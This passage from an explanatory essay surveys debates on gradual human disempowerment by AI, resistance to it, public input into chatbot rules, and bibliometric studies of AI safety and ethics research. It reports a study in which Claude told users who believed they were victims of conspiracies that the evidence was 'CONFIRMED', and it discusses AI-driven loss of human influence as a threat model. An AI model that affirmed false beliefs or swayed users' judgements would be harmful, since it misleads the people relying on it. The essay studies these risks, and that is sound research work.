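Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of control over the economy shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs because AI-run activity makes things like land and energy too expensive for them. Only the absolute kind clearly threatens survival, but a comfortable population with no influence would have little protection if its circumstances worsened.

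Kulveit and colleagues discuss four kinds of remedy. Researchers could measure how much influence AI has gained in each system. Governments could limit that influence, for example by requiring human oversight of certain decisions. Societies could strengthen human influence, perhaps with faster and more representative democratic procedures. The most ambitious remedy is to learn how to keep a whole civilisation of interacting institutions and AI systems aligned with human interests. Kulveit and colleagues stress that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough.

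Chin groups *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's paper under gradual loss of control, which Chin defines in Kasirzadeh's terms, as disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But the pathway Chin maps comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*. In this pathway, AI displaces workers until people can no longer afford what they need to live, and no critical event occurs.

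The difference affects what a government should look for. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society becomes fragile and then breaks down, so failing infrastructure and unstable markets would be warning signs. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, infrastructure and institutions keep working and the economy may boom, but people lose influence over those institutions. Better-protected power grids would help against a collapse but would not prevent this loss of influence.

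### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes the risk worse and omit feedback that would slow it. Societies notice what is happening to them and fight over it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI.

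Jedlička expects AI to divide people into those who depend on it for their living and those it has marginalized. He also expects regions to diverge. The European Union may absorb job losses better than the United States because it protects workers more strongly. Fear of a technological breakthrough could disrupt politics enough to redirect AI development before the breakthrough arrives, a possibility he calls the "social singularity". The future would then have many possible courses, rather than the steady decline the two papers describe.

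Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes society's capacity for self-correction as shrinking, which implies that it has some to begin with. The charge that the papers include only harmful feedback is therefore a little too strong. But she says little about why harmful feedback would overcome that capacity, and her scenario hardly mentions organised opposition.

Kulveit and colleagues say more about why coordination may fail. Companies that profit from replacing people have reason to lobby governments and win over the public. AI may give states unprecedented influence over culture, which would make it harder for opponents to organise. If people revolted, AI-run security forces could suppress them. A company or country that held back would also risk falling behind its competitors.

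Historical cases of resistance can't show which view is right, because they come from economies that ran on human labour. The Hollywood writers had bargaining power because studios needed their scripts. Resistance can fail even with such power, and Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers will lose that power as AI improves. The outcome would then depend on whether people organise while they are still needed. They have more time to do so if the process is slow, but there may never be an obvious moment to start.

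Jedlička concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that the world could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it. His critique is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of a smooth decline, but a weaker reason to think the danger is small.

### AI that serves its users

Some AI safety researchers object that the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe could not happen if every AI system faithfully served the person it worked for. A company's owner could ask whether a new arrangement would leave them powerless, and a loyal and capable AI would warn them and help prevent it. Shareholders would keep collecting profits from companies run by AI. People would not need to cooperate, because each could protect their own position. These critics accept that most people might lose their jobs and that a few might gain enormous power, but they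 regard that as a power grab by humans, which calls for different remedies.

Several of the paper's authors have replied that most AI systems will work for companies and governments, which serve human interests less well than they seem to. They add that even a chief executive or a prime minister has limited control over the institution they lead. They also argue that an organisation that waits days for people to weigh an AI's advice will lose to one that lets the AI act at once. The critics respond that an owner can let AI make every business decision and still choose how to spend the profits.

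The authors' best reply concerns conflicts between people whose AI systems are all loyal. Several states in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat, and these diplomats might agree to stop the race or compete to make the most credible threats. The author who gave this example did not know whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

David Krueger, another author of the paper, uses a similar thought experiment in a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*. If everyone woke up tomorrow a thousand times smarter, many would exploit flaws in laws and institutions that nobody had been clever enough to exploit. If only the head of an AI company woke up smarter, that person would hold extreme power. Making AI loyal to its users might therefore lead to something like anarchy, while making it loyal to its developer might lead to a dictatorship. Krueger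 adds that society might adapt if the change were smooth enough.

The objection succeeds against the claim that *all* humans would lose power, since it is hard to see how owners with loyal and capable AI would lose control of their wealth. It gives much less reassurance to people who own little and have influence today mainly because others need their work. It also assumes that developers can make AI reliably loyal, which they can't yet do.

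### Evidence from chatbot conversations

Direct evidence on any of this is scarce. The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), measures something narrower than the loss of influence over institutions. It used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

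They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position. Merely losing a skill does not count, so a driver who relies on GPS and can't navigate by the stars is no less empowered.

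A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the study mainly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. In some of the conversations studied, users believed they were victims of a conspiracy, and Claude told them the evidence was "CONFIRMED". Moderate or severe potential of any kind was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and stayed below 1% in those about software development.

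Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because users who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

The link to institutions is still a hypothesis, which the study doesn't test. Sharma and colleagues suggest that before people compete with autonomous AI, they will compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less faithfully, the economy and culture could drift away from those values even if people keep their jobs. Even someone who has accurate beliefs and acts on their own values in every conversation could have no influence over a state that no longer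 depends on them.

Its findings on user feedback bear more directly on the arguments about resistance and loyal AI. Among conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to rise, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. If people enjoy handing over their judgement, the backlash that Jedlička expects may come late, and an assistant trained on their approval may not protect their interests. But a rating records only a first reaction. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

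## How far AI safety research took up the criticism

On 16 and 17 November 2023, four months after Lazar and Nelson's editorial, researchers from AI safety and AI ethics met at a Stanford workshop on sociotechnical AI safety. The critics had objected both to what the safety field studied and to who decided what counts as safe. The field has since done much more about the first objection than the second.

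### A safety argument for including more people

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, argued at the workshop that one of the field's reasons for worrying about AI is also a reason to involve more people. His argument rests on a formal result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which studies a machine that pursues an incomplete list of the things its designer cares about. Resources are limited, so getting more of one thing eventually means having less of another. As long as anything left off the list is above its minimum, the machine can reduce it and spend the resources on something on the list. If the machine settles on a final state, everything left off the list will therefore be at its minimum.

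Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, or 20 in total. If the system counts only revenue and engagement, it will push each to about 7.1 and let the other two fall to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, the total drops to 14.1.

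At the workshop, Hadfield-Menell replaced one person's several goals with several people who each care about something different. Suppose four people start with 5 each and the system ignores one of them. The other three rise to about 5.8 and the fourth falls to 0, so being ignored harms that person as well as denying them the benefits.

This assumes the four amounts are independent except that they draw on the same resources. Some of the audience doubted that real systems work this way. If the fourth person's amount always equalled the first person's, the system would give those two about 3.2 each and the other two about 6.3 each. The fourth person would then keep something, though still less than 5, and the first would be worse off too.

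Even where the assumption holds, the argument shows only that a system should count everyone's interests. A designer who already knew what the fourth person wanted could add it to the list without consulting anyone. The case for participation also depends on designers often not knowing what people want, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the mathematics.

### Public input at two AI companies

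Researchers from two AI developers told the workshop how they had asked members of the public what rules a chatbot should follow. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind held eight focus groups by video with 44 people in the United States. Each group consisted of either women, Latino, African American or Southeast Asian participants, and discussed sample conversations with a chatbot. In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate, and the chatbot answers that after five years in industry the engineer no longer counts as underprivileged. One participant thought the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't judge this and referred the engineer to someone who could.

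The researchers turned such comments into 38 rules and compared them with the rules that developers had published for three chatbots. About 21% of the STELA rules concerned impartiality, compared with 4% for DeepMind's Sparrow and none for Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama 2. Rules against harmful content made up 11% of the STELA rules and between 30% and 73% of the developers'. Some of this second difference may exist because the researchers protected participants by not showing them very toxic conversations, which gave them less reason to ask for rules against such content.

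Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran a larger experiment using Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave and to propose their own. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 275 statements.

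To choose among them, the team used software that sorted voters into two groups with similar opinions. It then multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a statement:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to pass. If 86% of each group agreed, the score was 0.74 and it passed. If 90% of one group and 50% of the other agreed, the score was 0.45 and it failed, even if the first group was twice as large, so that 77% of all voters agreed. This test is much stricter than a majority vote, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The test still offers little protection to a minority whose members are spread across both groups.

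Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. They performed about equally well in language and mathematics. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test, although Valenzuela and Harding describe the differences as relatively small. It was also more willing to answer some controversial factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The team had no direct way to measure how well either model followed its constitution.

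In both projects the researchers kept most of the power to decide. Two of the STELA researchers drafted the rules, and outside experts checked them against what participants had said. Participants did not propose rules or control the materials. Anthropic's participants could propose rules, but the researchers wrote 21 opening statements, removed unsuitable proposals and reworded the rest. They rejected a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing the constitution could not give the model that ability. They also set the cut-off for including proposals so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

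These were mostly sensible choices, and Huang and colleagues document them openly. They also acknowledge that the public had no say in the company's organisation or governance. People at the workshop asked whether a study run by a leading developer could make a chatbot's rules democratically legitimate. Many also felt that adjusting a model with human feedback after its initial training comes too late in development. Dobbe and colleagues had wanted affected people to have channels to object, whereas these projects let people inform a developer that could still ignore them.

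Ideas also moved into AI ethics. Huang and colleagues published their paper at FAccT in 2024, and the same conference hosted a tutorial on sociotechnical AI safety. Stone writes in *What is Sociotechnical AI Safety?* that the organisers wanted to broaden the discussion of safety beyond alignment and existential risk, drawing on system safety and studies of labour.

### What safety researchers write about

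Two projects and a tutorial are too little evidence to show how far the whole field moved, and some researchers think the critics were wrong about where it started. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers that they had found by 1 November 2023, just before the workshop. They identified eight kinds of risk, most of which had little to do with extinction. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system unreliable. Others dealt with attacks on models, poor monitoring or robots that explore dangerously while they learn.

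The review is good evidence that AI safety is not only about extinction. It does less to rebut Lazar and Nelson's complaint that the agenda was too technical, because the most common type of work it found was designing and testing algorithms. The breadth it found also depends partly on its search terms, which included words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align". The review therefore counted many papers on reliable machine learning whose writers may never have considered themselves part of an AI safety community.

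Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later compared safety and ethics papers up to July 2025 to look for change over time. They used a language model to convert each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and compared the lists using a standard measure called cosine similarity. Over the years, safety abstracts became more similar to the average ethics abstract, but ethics abstracts did not move towards the safety average in the same way.

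AI writing tools may explain part of this by making all abstracts sound alike. But if they were the whole explanation, ethics abstracts should probably have moved towards safety too. The mix of papers may also have contributed. The safety collection combines the 383 papers from the earlier review with 1,397 others, many from the websites of laboratories and research institutes, including several institutes that study governance. If the newer papers come more often from those governance institutes, the average could shift even if no researcher changed subject.

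In the comparison, one of the researchers sorted the papers by topic. Accumulative systemic risks were among the most common topics in the safety papers' large category on monitoring, but the safety papers contained almost no methods that involve affected people and almost no work on reducing bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also deliberately left out work that calls itself sociotechnical AI safety, because they found it unclear what the term covers, so their figures may miss some of the work that took the criticism most seriously.

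### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship rather than topics. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among more than 100,000 from twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025. They labelled a paper pure safety if it had only safety keywords, such as "jailbreaking", pure ethics if it had only ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", and mixed if it had both. They gave authors the same labels, based on all their papers together.

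They then drew a network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers, linking any two who had written together. They report that 83.1% of the links connect people in the same camp. If people in two camps of similar size chose co-authors without regard to camp, the figure would be about half, so this looks like strong separation.

However, 51% of these repeat authors are mixed. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as ties between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, which can't be right. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because its keywords would count towards both their labels. Every tie among pure authors would therefore be within a camp, and the figure would be 100%.

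Judging by their other published percentages, Roytburg and Miller appear to have assigned each mixed author to either the safety camp or the ethics camp, but they do not explain how. Of the ties involving safety researchers, 73.5% are with other safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. For every tie between the camps, there are therefore about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics. Ties within a camp make up 4.9 of every 5.9, or 83%, which leaves no room for a third category.

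This matters because someone who works almost equally on both subjects could count as a safety researcher, and every paper they wrote with safety colleagues would then count as evidence of separation. The mixed label may also be applied too easily, since the safety keywords include "validation" and "explainability", which a fairness researcher might well use. The 83.1% is reasonable evidence that people tend to write with colleagues who lean the same way, but not that most of them stay within one camp.

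The finding about connections between the camps is weaker. In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but their results are about authors. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, which shows that the network depends on a few well-connected people however it is divided.

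They also measured the share of researcher pairs that a chain of at most five ties could connect. Such chains connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% after random relabelling, but only 15.0% of pairs within ethics. Ethics researchers were harder to link to one another than to safety researchers, so part of the apparent distance between the two fields comes from how loosely connected AI ethics is.

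The two studies are compatible, because a safety researcher can start writing about job losses with the same colleagues as before. That would make the abstracts more similar without changing the network. Roytburg and Miller also combined six years of papers into one network, so they can't show whether collaboration is growing. Their conference papers overlap only partly with Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, which includes preprints from laboratories.

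Together, these findings suggest that safety research has moved towards the subjects of AI ethics faster than it has brought in the people who study them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers who work in parallel may rediscover each other's ideas without citing them, or borrow the other side's concerns without changing their own priorities. A study of citations could test this, but Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead because they consider citations a noisier signal.

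### Objections to a wider meaning of "safety"

Some critics of the technology industry didn't want their concerns to become part of AI safety. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023), policy director at Data & Society, responded to a speech in which US Vice President Kamala Harris had used "AI safety" to cover both threats to humanity and harms to vulnerable people. Chen thought the term would steer reform towards standards, reporting requirements and audits, which companies could satisfy while continuing the surveillance and the weakening of workers' power that make AI profitable.

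Chen takes the precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. To protect Black Americans from white mobs, the Truman administration promised a right to safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made state violence seem legitimate as long as it followed procedure. Reformers ended up modernising the police, and the prison population grew.

One historical case can't show that AI policy will go the same way, and an audit can give workers evidence to use against an employer. But the two experiments in public input fit Chen's description fairly well, because they let people influence what a chatbot says but not discuss the company's business.

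People worried about extinction had the opposite fear. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), a report for the news site Semafor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction, says that preventing it and making banks' AI systems lend fairly are different problems and need different names. He suspects that some researchers on bias want to broaden the term to undermine work against extinction. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asks people to name the particular risk they mean. Others fear that if safety includes disputes about content moderation, conservatives will dismiss all of it, including work on biological weapons, as "woke AI".

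Alondra Nelson replies in the same article that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had always given safety a broad meaning. Nelson says Britain's AI Safety Institute narrowed it in 2023 to technical questions about future systems. Both histories are partly true, because the word had different meanings in different communities. Wang sees an advantage in this, because a loosely shared term lets groups work together without first agreeing on a definition. Such a term can also hide disagreements about whose safety a policy protects.

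Yudkowsky's point about names is sound, but it applies only to widening the field by adding harms. Adding unfair loans, for example, puts two different problems under one name. "Gradual Disempowerment" instead adds possible causes of a harm the field already studied, human extinction, by examining how markets and governments might contribute to it. Kasirzadeh's accumulative account connects the two approaches by treating some present harms as possible causes of a later collapse.

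### Official uptake and retreat

Governments first adopted the broad meaning of AI safety and then partly abandoned it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered civil rights and job losses as well as biosecurity, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The following month, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

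Albergotti's sources had feared this kind of political reaction, although nobody can show that the broader definition caused it. Britain's new scope includes fraud and child abuse, which are harms that people already suffer, so the country did not return to a concern with extinction alone. But the scope still leaves out much of what AI ethics researchers had wanted to add.

The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has kept more of the wider agenda. The January 2025 edition had a section on bias and discussed six systemic risks, including job losses, market concentration, privacy and damage to the environment. Roytburg and Miller's complaint that the report largely neglects bias and fairness is therefore too harsh on that edition. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope and covers two systemic risks: effects on the labour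 market and threats to human autonomy, such as people relying on AI so much that their own critical thinking weakens.
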